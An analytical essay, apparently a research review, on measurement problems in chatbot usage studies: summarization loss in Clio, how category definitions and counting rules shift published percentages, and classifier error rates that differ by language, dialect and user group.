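Tamkin and colleagues note that several groups may describe the same behavior. Clio's naming method can make this overlap hard to see, because the naming model receives 50 summaries from a group and 50 from just outside it, and must choose a name that distinguishes them. For example, two groups of conversations with tenants could be named "Draft letters to recover rental deposits" and "Explain deductions from rental deposits". A reader who looks up only one would underestimate how many people ask about deposits.

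Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. The rule on accounts keeps one very active user from appearing as a trend, but both rules remove rare uses from the published results. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, and a sample of 100,000 contains 120 conversations about disputes with landlords. The report lists them as 0.12% of the sample if they form one group, but omits them if differences in wording split them into four groups of 30. More often, conversations about a rare use join a larger group whose title doesn't mention that use.

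If researchers calculate percentages only from the groups that remain, every other use also looks slightly more common. With 4% of conversations discarded, a use with a true share of 10% would appear as 10.4%.

Anthropic's safety team works without these minimums, so it can see small groups that the public can't. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact number of groups secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

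Some published rates are far too low for grouping to produce. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week with the same tool under its new name, Anthropic Insights. It reports that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and that about 0.002% broke its election rules. Those rates amount to at most about 25 and 5 conversations in the sample. To find so few, a model has to answer a specific question about each conversation, and it matters a great deal whether it works from the transcript or a summary. If a user asks about a ballot measure at the end of a long conversation about homework, a summary is likely to leave that out. With only five cases, missing one or wrongly adding one changes the rate by a fifth.

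### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measured how much summarizing changes a percentage. To find out, researchers would have to label the same conversations twice, once from the transcripts and once from the summaries. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for chatbot conversations. The tests of Urania by Liu and colleagues don't provide one, because Urania and the simplified Clio both start from summaries.

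The closest comparison of full texts with summaries is of research papers. *GUIDE* (2025) describes a system that uses related papers to give advice on research ideas. With GPT-4o-mini, the system's precision among the 30% it rated highest was 45.0% with full papers and 44.7% with summaries. With two other models, the differences were 0.3 points and zero. But research papers are well organized, and the summaries kept what the system needed, which was each paper's contribution and what was new about it. In a chatbot conversation, the property that researchers want to count may appear only in a passing remark, which a summary could leave out.

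Labeling the same conversations from their transcripts and from their summaries would directly test what is lost. At the prices in Clio's 2024 cost estimate, summarizing 100,000 WildChat conversations and labeling them both ways would cost less than $100. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, the classifier finds 100 housing disputes when it reads the transcripts, but only 70 of those and 5 others when it reads the summaries. The measured rate would fall from 10% to 7.5%.

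People would then have to read the 35 conversations on which the two labels differ, because the transcript label isn't always right. A classifier has more chances to mislabel a long transcript because of a passing mention of a landlord, which a summary might rightly leave out. Researchers should also report results separately for short and long conversations, since an average over mostly short ones could hide large losses in the long ones.

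## How the choice of categories changes the counts

Even a classifier that reads full transcripts and never misapplies its labeling prompt produces percentages that depend on how the categories are defined. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) sorted roughly 14,000 messages that programmers using JetBrains programming tools sent to a coding assistant into 16 types of request. Sometimes a programmer pastes in a stack trace, the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes, and types nothing else. That could be a request to fix the fault or only to find its cause, which have separate labels. Slinko and colleagues counted these messages as requests for a fix.

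Some messages could be labeled as either a repair or an investigation. If the rule is to label them as repairs, a classifier that labels one as an investigation has made a mistake. But another team could write the opposite rule, which would make "investigation" the correct label and lower the share of repairs, the most common type at 25.9%, without changing the classifier's error rates. Reference labels from people who apply the rule can reveal the classifier's mistakes, but they can't show that the rule itself is questionable, because the people follow it too.

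David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 usage study, has called classifying messages "an art rather than a science" because no two messages are alike and researchers rarely see the full context. His study shows how much the results depend on classification choices.

### From 24 topics to six groups

Chatterji and colleagues merged 21 of their 24 topics into six groups and put the other three under "Other/Unknown". The three largest groups were Practical Guidance (28.3% of messages), Writing (28.1%) and Seeking Information (21.3%). Together they make up the "nearly 80%" in the paper's abstract.

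The labeling prompt, which OpenAI has published in full, has example messages for each topic. "How do black holes work?" is an example of Tutoring or Teaching, which belongs to Practical Guidance. "What is regenerative agriculture?" is an example of Specific Information, which belongs to Seeking Information. Both users want an explanation, and "What is photosynthesis?" could go either way. Tutoring or Teaching made up 10.2% of all messages, so the line between the two topics matters a great deal:

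| Tutoring messages counted as information instead | Practical Guidance | Seeking Information |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| A third | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| All | 18.1% | 31.5% |

With the last definition, Seeking Information would be the most common use of ChatGPT and Practical Guidance would be third. OpenAI's choice is defensible, because a tutor, unlike a web page, adapts to the student. But that choice partly determines how the three groups rank.

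Several other topics could also fit more than one category. Translation, at 4.5% of messages, counts as Writing, even when the user only asks how to say "good morning" in Japanese. A request for slides for a tax law conference counts as Multimedia. An explanation of derivatives counts as tutoring, while an explanation of inheritance in the programming language Java counts as Technical Help. Measuring how much people use ChatGPT to learn would require combining messages from several categories.

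### Messages or conversations

Slinko and colleagues' classifier receives each message alone. If a programmer types "yes, go ahead", the classifier has no information about whether the assistant had just offered to write a test or delete a file. OpenAI's classifiers also receive up to ten earlier messages, which usually show what the user was agreeing to. But OpenAI cuts every message off at 5,000 characters, so if a user pastes in a long contract and types "translate this" underneath, the request may be lost.

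Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give long conversations. Chatterji and colleagues drew a sample of conversations and picked one message at random from each, so a conversation with 80 messages counted as much as one with two messages. For its monthly figures, OpenAI now samples messages directly, so the longer conversation counts 40 times as much. The company says the change caused some variations in the reported shares.

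Counting messages instead of conversations can change the results a lot when long conversations are about different things from short ones. Suppose 90 people each send two messages about a recipe, and ten people each send 42 messages about a piece of code. Code makes up 10% of the conversations but 420 of the 600 messages, or 70%. The 10% figure is better for measuring how often people come to a chatbot for help with code, and the 70% figure is better for measuring how much of the chatbot's use is about code. OpenAI's study picked one message per conversation, so its percentages are closer to shares of conversations, although commentators usually quote them as shares of all messages.

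### One request or all of them

A single message can contain two requests, such as "Translate this letter from my landlord and tell me whether I have to reply." OpenAI's topic prompt allows only one label, so the classifier has to choose between the translation and the advice. Slinko and colleagues also allow only one label and tell the classifier to pick the dominant request.

Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of the company's workplace assistant M365 Copilot, lists every work activity in a conversation, and most conversations had more than one. To avoid counting the same conversation several times, the study uses fractional counts, so a conversation with two activities adds half a count to each.

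In an invented sample of 100 conversations, everyone wants a text written, and 40 people also want the facts in it checked. The three ways of counting give very different rates for fact-checking:

| Rule | Writing | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant request only | 100% | 0% |
| Every request | 100% | 40% |
| Fractional counts | 80% | 20% |

Giving each conversation a single label undercounts uses that usually accompany something else, even common ones. Allowing several labels avoids this but gives the classifier more chances to add a false one. If a model decides separately on each of 332 activities, and wrongly adds each one to 0.1% of conversations, it produces about one false label for every three conversations. When the model must choose exactly one label, each mistake moves a conversation from the correct category to a wrong one.

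### Messages that fit nowhere

Category schemes differ in how they treat questions about the chatbot itself, such as "Who made you?" OpenAI has a topic for these questions but merges it into Other/Unknown in its published groups. Slinko and colleagues give them their own label. In their review of category schemes, Daepp and Slaughter cite Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), who treat "meta-conversation", such as talk about a chatbot's capabilities, as a separate kind of use.

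OpenAI's prompt also says that the label "other" should be "pretty rare". This discourages a classifier from using "other" for difficult messages, but leads it to assign messages that fit no topic to the nearest one. Suppose 5% of messages fit no topic and the classifier labels only 1% of messages as "other". If half of the remaining 4% went to a topic with a true share of 2%, its measured share would double to 4%.

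A leftover category can also have a misleading name. In OpenAI's prompt, Expressing is whatever is neither Asking nor Doing, so "ok thanks" belongs there. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the public page for the monthly figures, describes Expressing as sharing views or feelings, which hardly fits "ok thanks". OpenAI put Expressing at 11% of usage in 2025. Because the category includes such messages, that figure doesn't measure how often people confide in ChatGPT, even if every label is right.

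### Fine categories and categories made by models

"My car won't start; what should I try?" is one of OpenAI's examples of How-To Advice. It could also go in a finer category, such as car repair, or an even finer one, such as faulty batteries. Finer categories are more informative, but they create more borderline cases, so labelers disagree more often.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, measured this on software engineering material such as bug reports and source code. They used language models to generate alternatives to eight sets of categories that researchers had made by hand, working from the same material. They tested two methods. In TnT-LLM, a model reads summaries in batches and keeps revising a list of categories. CLIMB first groups similar items and then has a model name the groups, much as Clio does. Three models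 then independently assigned every item to a category. The table shows how well they agreed on 483 discussion threads about quantum software, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two labelers. The human-made scheme for these threads had four levels, with five categories at the top and 69 at the bottom.

| Level | Categories by TnT-LLM | Categories by CLIMB | Human-made categories |
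|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 0.469 | 0.650 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.664 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.676 | 0.446 |
| 4 (finest) | 0.372 | 0.469 | 0.429 |

Seven of the eight sets of categories had more than one level, which gives 21 comparisons between the broadest and finest levels. Agreement was lower at the finest level in 19 of them. In the other two, both for human-made categories of errors in code, it rose slightly. Alpha, unlike raw agreement, can rise at finer levels because it corrects for chance agreement, which falls as the number of categories grows. Raw agreement can't rise because labelers who choose different broad categories also disagree at every level below.

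The human-made categories were no easier to apply than the generated ones. At the finest level, the human-made categories averaged 0.585, while those from TnT-LLM ranged from 0.567 to 0.647, depending on the model that wrote them, and those from CLIMB ranged from 0.489 to 0.586. The labelers were all language models, which may share habits that people don't have, and they labeled bug reports rather than conversations. Still, one would expect this pattern in any scheme with many neighboring categories.

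In chatbot studies, the share of conversations in a broad group is usually more reliable than the share in a topic within it. If a classifier labels an editing request as personal writing, the share for Writing stays the same because both topics belong to that group. Combining topics doesn't correct mistakes between groups or settle which group tutoring belongs in.

CLIMB did about as well as people when the categories followed from the words in the text. It did worse when a reader had to infer something, such as why software fails only some of the time. By analogy, a tool that groups conversations by similarity should be better at finding conversations about rental deposits than conversations in which someone is putting off a difficult phone call. Researchers using a fixed list could include a question about putting things off, but only if they thought of it in advance.

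On the quantum threads, TnT-LLM produced more than three times as many categories as the human-made scheme, although the researchers had specified how many to make. Having that many categories can split one use across several of them, as Clio's overlapping groups do.

Evaluations of generated categories often report coverage, the share of items that labelers could place in a category besides "other". Nakashima and colleagues did not report it because some of their items belonged in "other". In a usage study, high coverage could mean either that the categories fit the conversations or that the classifier forced conversations into categories that did not fit.

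### One email and the 1.9%

Suppose someone writes to ChatGPT: "Can you fix the tone of this email to my sister? We haven't spoken since Dad's funeral, and I cry every time I reread it." OpenAI's topic prompt tells the classifier to select the "capability" the user is interested in. The user wants help with a draft, so the correct topic is Edit or Critique Provided Text, which falls under Writing.

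If the user didn't provide a draft, "help me write to my sister" would be labeled Personal Writing or Communication, which is also in the Writing group. If the user asked "My sister won't speak to me, what should I do?", the label would be Relationships and Personal Reflection, which belongs to Self-Expression. Other researchers might count all three requests as personal guidance, because each user is trying to repair a relationship. A study of emotional support might ask whether the user expresses distress, and would include the person who cries over the email.

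Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages fell under Relationships and Personal Reflection and 10.6% were editing requests. Nobody has published how many of those editing requests concern a painful personal matter. If one in ten did, adding them would raise the 1.9% to about 3%. If one in five did, the total would be about 4%, more than double the published share.

The topic also leaves out some messages readers might expect. "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" is an example of Games and Role Play, and "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" is an example of Greetings and Chitchat. But the topic includes "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?", which could be a request for restaurant ideas.

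Deming used the 1.9% figure to rebut a *Harvard Business Review* article that used online forums to rank therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. His rebuttal holds up, because even 4% would be far below the top use. The 1.9% figure is much less useful for estimating how many people take personal troubles to ChatGPT. A yes-or-no question about whether each conversation involves personal troubles would be better for that, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the user also wants an email edited.

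### Why Claude users seem to delegate more

In July 2025, 52% of ChatGPT messages were labeled Asking. A year earlier, Asking and Doing had been about equally common, so the share of Doing had fallen. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that "directive" conversations, in which users hand a task over to Claude completely, had become more common. These trends may not mean that Claude users were delegating more and ChatGPT users less, because Doing and "directive" are different categories.

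But Doing and delegation are different. The tenant sent six Doing messages, for the letter and its revisions. In Anthropic's scheme, her conversation would probably count as "augmentation", which includes working on a task in several rounds, learning and getting feedback. This difference alone would make directive conversations rarer than Doing messages.

The choice of which conversations to count has the opposite effect. Anthropic's figures cover only conversations that match a job task, while OpenAI's cover all messages, and people more often want something produced when they are at work. Suppose 60% of work messages and 30% of personal messages are Doing. If half of all messages are about work, 45% of all messages are Doing. If the work share then falls to 30% as personal use grows, roughly as happened on ChatGPT, the share of Doing falls to 39%. A study that counts only work messages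 would find 60% both times. OpenAI could therefore report a decline in Doing even if nobody changed how they used ChatGPT for work or personal tasks.

Anthropic's users may also in fact delegate more, since many are programmers. The published figures aren't enough to separate this from the effect of the definitions. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, so the trend toward delegation had not continued steadily.

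### Three ways to match conversations to jobs

All three companies also relate conversations to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in their jobs. It lists roughly 20,000 tasks from more than 900 occupations and groups them into broader "work activities", with 332 at an intermediate level and 41 at the most general. Each company uses the catalog differently, so their results are less comparable than the shared source makes them look.

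| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | Conversation | Conversation | Single message, read with earlier ones |
| Level of O*NET | Individual tasks | 332 intermediate activities | 332 intermediate activities |
| Number of labels | The most relevant task | Every activity, for the user and for Copilot separately | The most applicable activity, for the user only |

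*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025), which reanalyzes Anthropic's public data, uses the share of conversations linked to each task to measure how much people use AI for it. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft first applied its method to about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. OpenAI followed that approach but kept only one label per message.

OpenAI's prompt includes the example message "french revolution causes", with "Research historical or social issues" as the correct label. This is a work activity, though the sender could easily be a student with homework, so OpenAI publishes separate shares for messages that its other classifier labels as work-related. Microsoft might give the same exchange one label for the user, who is researching history, and another for Copilot, which is explaining it. Anthropic might match it to a task from a history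 teacher's job, and the question would then count toward education.

In the main dataset of *AI in the Enterprise*, Microsoft labeled 176,803 activities that users were trying to carry out and 342,471 that Copilot carried out. Comparisons with OpenAI's results should therefore use the labels for users' activities.

The level of detail in the categories also affects how concentrated use appears. Anthropic found more than 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. In OpenAI's study, five of the 41 general activities accounted for nearly half of messages. These numbers don't show that ChatGPT use is more concentrated than Claude.ai use, because one general activity can contain hundreds of tasks.

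*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tries to reproduce Anthropic's results on public data by matching WildChat conversations to O*NET tasks. It reports relatively less use for education than Anthropic did, and more for protective services, such as policing. WildChat has different users from Claude, and the index has its own system for matching conversations to tasks, so either could explain the difference. Running that system on Claude conversations, or Anthropic's on WildChat, would help separate the two explanations.

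Some of the difficulty comes from the catalog itself, because many O*NET tasks combine several activities and it is often unclear which part of a task is relevant (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026, *Where can AI be used?*). For example, one task is to select banding methods that permit the identification of chromosome pairs. A biologist who asks a chatbot to help choose a method is doing only part of that task, and her question has much in common with other people's questions about choosing methods. Cai and colleagues split the tasks into 15,989 "atomic" activities, such as "select method", and arranged these under 1,113 more general ones.

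### Whether everyone should use the same categories

A shared scheme would let readers compare companies directly. OpenAI (2026) argues that policymakers lack consistent, comparable information on how people use AI, and offers its own regularly updated figures as a standard reference. Its 24 topics are already something of a standard, because the company published the prompts and academics such as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused them. The scheme by Cai and colleagues is a more ambitious candidate for classifying work, with about 40,000 activities. So far they have used it to classify AI products and robots. Chatbot conversations would be harder to classify, because a conversation can drift from one activity to another.

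Slinko and colleagues had good reason to keep a separate scheme. They had refined their 16 categories on the kind of sessions they were studying, and published alternatives would have mixed requests to run a command with requests to change the code. For a company that builds coding tools, this distinction matters more than comparability with ChatGPT. More broadly, Daepp and Slaughter object that the common schemes come from research on search engines or economic tasks, and that researchers need validated classifiers for the other ways people use AI in their lives. If O*NET became the only standard, a conversation about loneliness would either be left out of the statistics or be counted as a counselor's task.

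Sharing categories would not be enough to make counts comparable. Slinko and colleagues had three models apply the same definitions, and the models agreed on 76.1% of labels. Two companies using the same categories but different classifiers could therefore publish different rates for identical conversations. When the researchers used one classifier on several collections of coding sessions, the mix of requests differed visibly between collections. Because the definitions and model were the same, they could attribute the differences to the sessions with some confidence, though the classifier may make more mistakes on some collections than on others.

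Companies can keep their own categories and still make their results easier to compare by publishing counts for their most detailed categories. OpenAI explains how it merges its 24 topics, but its downloadable monthly data contain only the merged groups, so an outsider who thinks tutoring is a way of seeking information can't move tutoring into that group. Researchers could also run several companies' prompts on the same public conversations and publish how the labels overlap. With 1,000 WildChat conversations, for example, they could count how many of those with mostly Doing messages are also directive under Anthropic's definition.

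## Errors that differ between languages, dialects and groups of users

A classifier can apply the same categories to every conversation and still make more mistakes with some people's conversations than with others'. If its true positive rate (TPR) or false positive rate (FPR) differs between the groups, places or periods that a study compares, the study has a differential error. Such an error can produce a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose that 2% of the conversations in each of two languages involve a housing dispute, and that the classifier is more easily fooled in one of them:

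| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 2% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 5% | 8% |
| Measured rate | 6.7% | 9.6% |

A report based on these labels would say that housing disputes are over 40% more common in language B.

If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both languages, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so equal true rates always produce equal measured rates. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, true rates of 2% and 4% would be measured as 6.7% and 8.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.7 percentage points but keeps its direction.

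*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a strict condition for unbiased comparisons, that labeling errors average zero within every group. A simple difference between two groups' rates is unbiased if the average error is the same in both groups. Because language models make different mistakes, the size of a reported gap can depend on which model labeled the conversations.

A single accuracy figure for the whole corpus hides differences in error rates between groups. In the example, the classifier labels about 93% of all conversations correctly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that systematic errors of this kind can mislead an analysis even when accuracy and agreement are high. To find them, researchers need to check a large sample from each group separately. Reliably distinguishing a false positive rate of 5% from one of 8% takes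 roughly 1,000 conversations without the property in each language.

### What invented conversations show about languages

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations written by Claude in 15 languages, with about 1,300 in each. Clio put 95.4% of the English conversations in the right category, 94.4% of the Japanese, 94.1% of the Hindi and 92.7% of the Georgian, the lowest of the 15. The gap between English and Georgian is probably too large to be chance, but it is small and would matter mainly for rare topics. If the errors fall evenly on the other 19 categories, a topic with a true share of 0.5% would be measured at 0.72% in English and 0.85% in Georgian.

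These figures describe Georgian as Claude writes it. A model that doesn't know a slang expression won't put it in a test conversation, so the test can't reveal that the model misreads it.

Text that language models write in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, can differ greatly from what people write in it. The six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) were more likely to continue a text in Standard American English, even when all the preceding text was in the dialect. When models do write in the dialect, their text is more positive in tone than human writing and relies on stereotypes, according to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026). A test set that a model wrote "in African American English" would therefore contain too little of the dialect, and some of it would be stereotyped.

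Conversations written by a model also tend to leave out mixed languages. A tenant in Delhi might type "mera landlord deposit wapas nahi de raha, plz help", which is Hindi in Latin letters with some English words. A model asked to write a Hindi conversation will most likely use standard Hindi in Devanagari script.

The same goes for the many people who write in a second language. Daepp and Slaughter found that in Asia and Africa, the share of users whose main chatbot language was English was larger than the estimated share of the population that speaks it. Clio's 95.4% figure is for fluent English, so it may not apply to much of the English that people type.

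Public conversations only partly fill these gaps. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76.3% of a sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M were in English, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. At that rate, a researcher would need to sample about 60,000 conversations to get 100 in Hindi.

### Experiments with the same content in several languages

Researchers can separate a classifier's mistakes from real differences between users by giving it the same content in different languages. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, did this with exam questions in 23 languages. They paired each question once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, and asked three models whether each answer was correct. Jev is a cheap model that outputs only a probability for each possible judgment, and the other two are ordinary language models.

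| Model | Same judgment as in English | Main errors added in other languages | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | Few of any kind | $0.82 |
| Jev | 93.4% | Accepting wrong answers | $0.026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | Rejecting correct answers | $0.16 |

Jev did well in languages with plenty of training text. In low-resource languages, which have little, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English in 8.25% of its judgments, compared with 1.03% for GPT-6.1. Half of the answers were wrong by design, so Jev newly accepted about one wrong answer in six. Even after subtracting the wrong answers that it accepted only in English, its false positive rate was at least 13 percentage points higher than in English. The amount of training text wasn't the only factor, because Jev's judgments agreed with its English ones 77.5% of the time in Yoruba but 96.8% in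 Albanian, which also counts as low-resource.

In a usage study, Jev's pattern would make a property look more common among Yoruba speakers, and Qwen's would make it look rarer. Two companies with different classifiers could therefore report opposite gaps for the same conversations. The size of the effect wouldn't carry over directly, since wrong exam answers, unlike most conversations, are meant to be tempting. Still, a model at a thirtieth of the price is especially attractive for a study of millions of conversations.

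How much a model's judgments differ between languages depends heavily on the task. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured how consistently one model judged the same items across languages. Kappa was 0.55 on difficult exam questions and 0.20 on reading comprehension, although the model was right more often on reading comprehension (63% against 56%). So accuracy on a task doesn't predict whether the errors fall equally on every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found an average kappa of about 0.3 with older models.

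Other labeling tasks also vary:

- On Mandarin stories, where the task was to mark elements of the plot, the best model in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) had an agreement of 0.794 with human labelers, who reached 0.872 with each other.
- On names of people, places and organizations, three models agreed strongly with human labelers on a Greek dataset and weakly on a Czech one, according to *Universal NER v2* (2026). Plenty of Czech text exists online, so the dataset or its labeling rules may matter as much as the language.
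- On harmful content in Singapore, a small classifier described in *LionGuard 2* (2025) scored 88.1 for Singlish, the local form of English, 87.8 for Chinese, 78.4 for Malay and 66.6 for Tamil. The score, F1, combines the TPR with the share of positive labels that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

The Singapore classifier works from embeddings, the lists of numbers that grouping tools also use. When its developers used a different embedding model, the classifier scored 61.1 for Singlish and 3.8 for Tamil. Clio avoids this weakness by embedding English summaries, but any mistake in translating a conversation into its summary then affects the grouping.

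### Checks on real conversations

Few usage studies report accuracy by language or country. *ShareChat* (2025) used a multilingual model to label messages from five chatbot platforms, but the human check covered 100 messages, all in English. Multilingual work is also rare in research on using models to judge other models' answers. Of 650 papers on that practice in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), only 33 dealt with multilingual or low-resource settings, and most relied on a single model.

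Roy Chowdhury and Garimella do report agreement by country, for the classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use and for the one that separates Asking, Doing and Expressing:

| Country | Conversations checked | Kappa, work/coursework/personal | Kappa, Asking/Doing/Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 47 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Pakistan | 48 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Brazil | 50 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
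| Nigeria | 49 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Nigeria, where most conversations are in English, has the lowest agreement in both columns. But with about 50 conversations per country, chance alone can move these kappas by roughly 0.15 in the first column and 0.25 in the second. The check shows that the classifiers work in all four countries, but the sample is far too small to show that they work equally well.

The language label can itself be wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella detected each conversation's language with an ordinary program. Because it often misidentifies Hindi or Urdu written in Latin letters, they recorded only whether a conversation was in the country's dominant language. In India, 88.6% of Doing conversations were in English, compared with 68.7% of Expressing ones. They attribute most of this gap to the topics people express themselves about. Some of it could come from the detector, because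 a message like "gud mrng bro" gives it less evidence than a pasted report does.

### Dialect

The best-known evidence of differential error comes from an earlier generation of classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 finding that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all five. The classifiers had learned from examples labeled by people who were quicker to see offense in the dialect.

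Current language models follow written instructions instead, but the problem remains. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each version.

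| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Names had much smaller effects. A name associated with Black Americans changed the share of "yes" answers by 1.2 points for "aggressive" and lowered it by 6 points for "self-disciplined". Removing names from the conversations in a usage study would remove their influence but not that of dialect, which is present throughout the text.

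Törnberg rejects the objection that the models are only applying the conventional meaning of "professional tone", which is standard English, because the dialect is as rule-governed as any other. The objection also doesn't apply to anger and toxicity, since the content was identical. However, Törnberg's texts are a harder test than most real conversations because he applied the dialect's features systematically, while real writers use them to varying degrees.

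He didn't ask about the labels that usage studies report most, such as whether a conversation is about work. Errors in those labels may also differ between groups. The most common error that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found in their work classifier was labeling personal conversations as work, in 15 of 194 cases, when people asked personal questions in professional language. If formal wording makes a classifier more likely to choose "work", informal wording or dialect may make it less likely to, and the measured work share would be too low for people who write that way on the job.

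Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, had people label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only the judgments of African American labelers who speak the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on general American English and 60% on African American English. The rate also more than doubled for models based on GPT. Different people set the standard for the two kinds of tweet, which could have inflated the gap if the dialect speakers had been reluctant to see anger. But they reported every emotion more often than the other labelers did, except disgust in the dialect tweets.

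False positive rates like SpanEmo's are enough to produce a large measured difference between groups that are equally angry. If 20% of the messages in both groups were angry and the classifier detected 70% of those, the measured rates would be 34% and 62%. Dorn and colleagues also found more predicted anger in neighborhoods with more African American residents, a correlation of 0.27. A classifier with this fault would produce such a correlation even if everyone were equally angry.

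### Gender, age and other groups

The evidence for other groups is thinner and more mixed. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a test of whether a model disagrees more with human raters from some demographic groups than from others. Across three datasets, error rates were mostly similar between groups, and none of the 21 differences tested remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with raters from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. These results concern the people who judge a text, so a model that agrees equally well with every group of raters could still make more errors on text by some groups of writers.

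A 2021 study found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Earlier work had shown that classifiers can wrongly treat words for identities as signs of toxicity if those words appear often in abusive training examples. A classifier could mislabel messages from people who mention a disability for the same reason, but tests by disability or age are much rarer than tests by dialect.

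Studies of gender have an additional problem, because companies often don't know a user's gender and infer it from the name. This works poorly for names that both sexes use, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention as a particular concern in India. Their participants reported their own gender, and in India coursework made up 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. If inferring gender from names had misclassified 15% of each sex, and the groups were equally large, the measured gap would have been 5.6 points instead of 8.

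When a study uses a model to guess who is a native speaker, the model's errors can hide almost all of a gap between native and second-language speakers. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), models without special training mostly answered American or British when asked to identify a writer's native language from an English text, whatever the writer's background. A study using those labels would count nearly all the second-language writers as native speakers.

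### Why the errors differ

Training data is the most obvious cause of these differences. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated filters for quality and toxicity remove it. Daepp and Slaughter found that 15 models averaged 64.6 on an exam-style test in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 in African languages.

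Translation can both introduce errors and hide them. In Daepp and Slaughter's study, GPT-4o-mini classified conversations in their original language and also translated them into English for the human labelers. If it misunderstood an idiom, the labelers would read a fluent translation containing the same mistake and would tend to confirm the wrong label.

Daepp and Slaughter's main finding is that people in poorer countries use chatbots more for schooling and less for leisure. Their labeling prompt counts formal or structured questions, like those on a school assignment, as schooling. If curious adults in some countries phrase their questions more formally, perhaps because they learned English at school, the classifier would count some of their leisure use as schooling. Daepp and Slaughter validated the classifier on users from all four World Bank income groups but report only the combined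 results. The correlation with income is strong (−0.64 for schooling), so this error probably doesn't explain all of it. Publishing separate error rates for low-income and high-income countries would show how much of the correlation the error explains.

Category definitions can also affect results for some countries more than others, even if the classifier applies them perfectly. Conversations about earning money online, for example through YouTube, made up 5.7% of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian sample and were among the most common work topics there. A student's question about a YouTube channel could count as work or as personal use. Counting no conversations about earning money online as work could lower India's 18.5% work share by up to 5.7 points but would hardly change Nigeria's, where the topic is rare.

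Finally, the people who provide reference labels may misread the same messages as the model, in which case comparing their labels with the model's won't reveal its errors. Among some African Americans, "You're a fool" is often friendly banter, but an outsider may read it as an insult. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the example of an older labeler who is asked how young people use "slay" and will tend to rely on the few young people they know. Dorn and colleagues found that profanity influenced the labels of both the models and the labelers from outside the community more than it influenced those of labelers from inside it.

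### Elder care in Japanese and Chinese conversations

Tamkin and colleagues published a comparison between languages that is specific enough to test against these error patterns. They ran Clio on 2,281,911 Claude conversations from October and November 2024 and reported that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. They had found a group of conversations titled "Research and develop solutions for aging populations and elderly care". For each group, they divided a language's share of the group by its share of the whole sample. A ratio of 2 for Japanese would mean that the measured rate of the topic is twice as high in Japanese conversations as overall.

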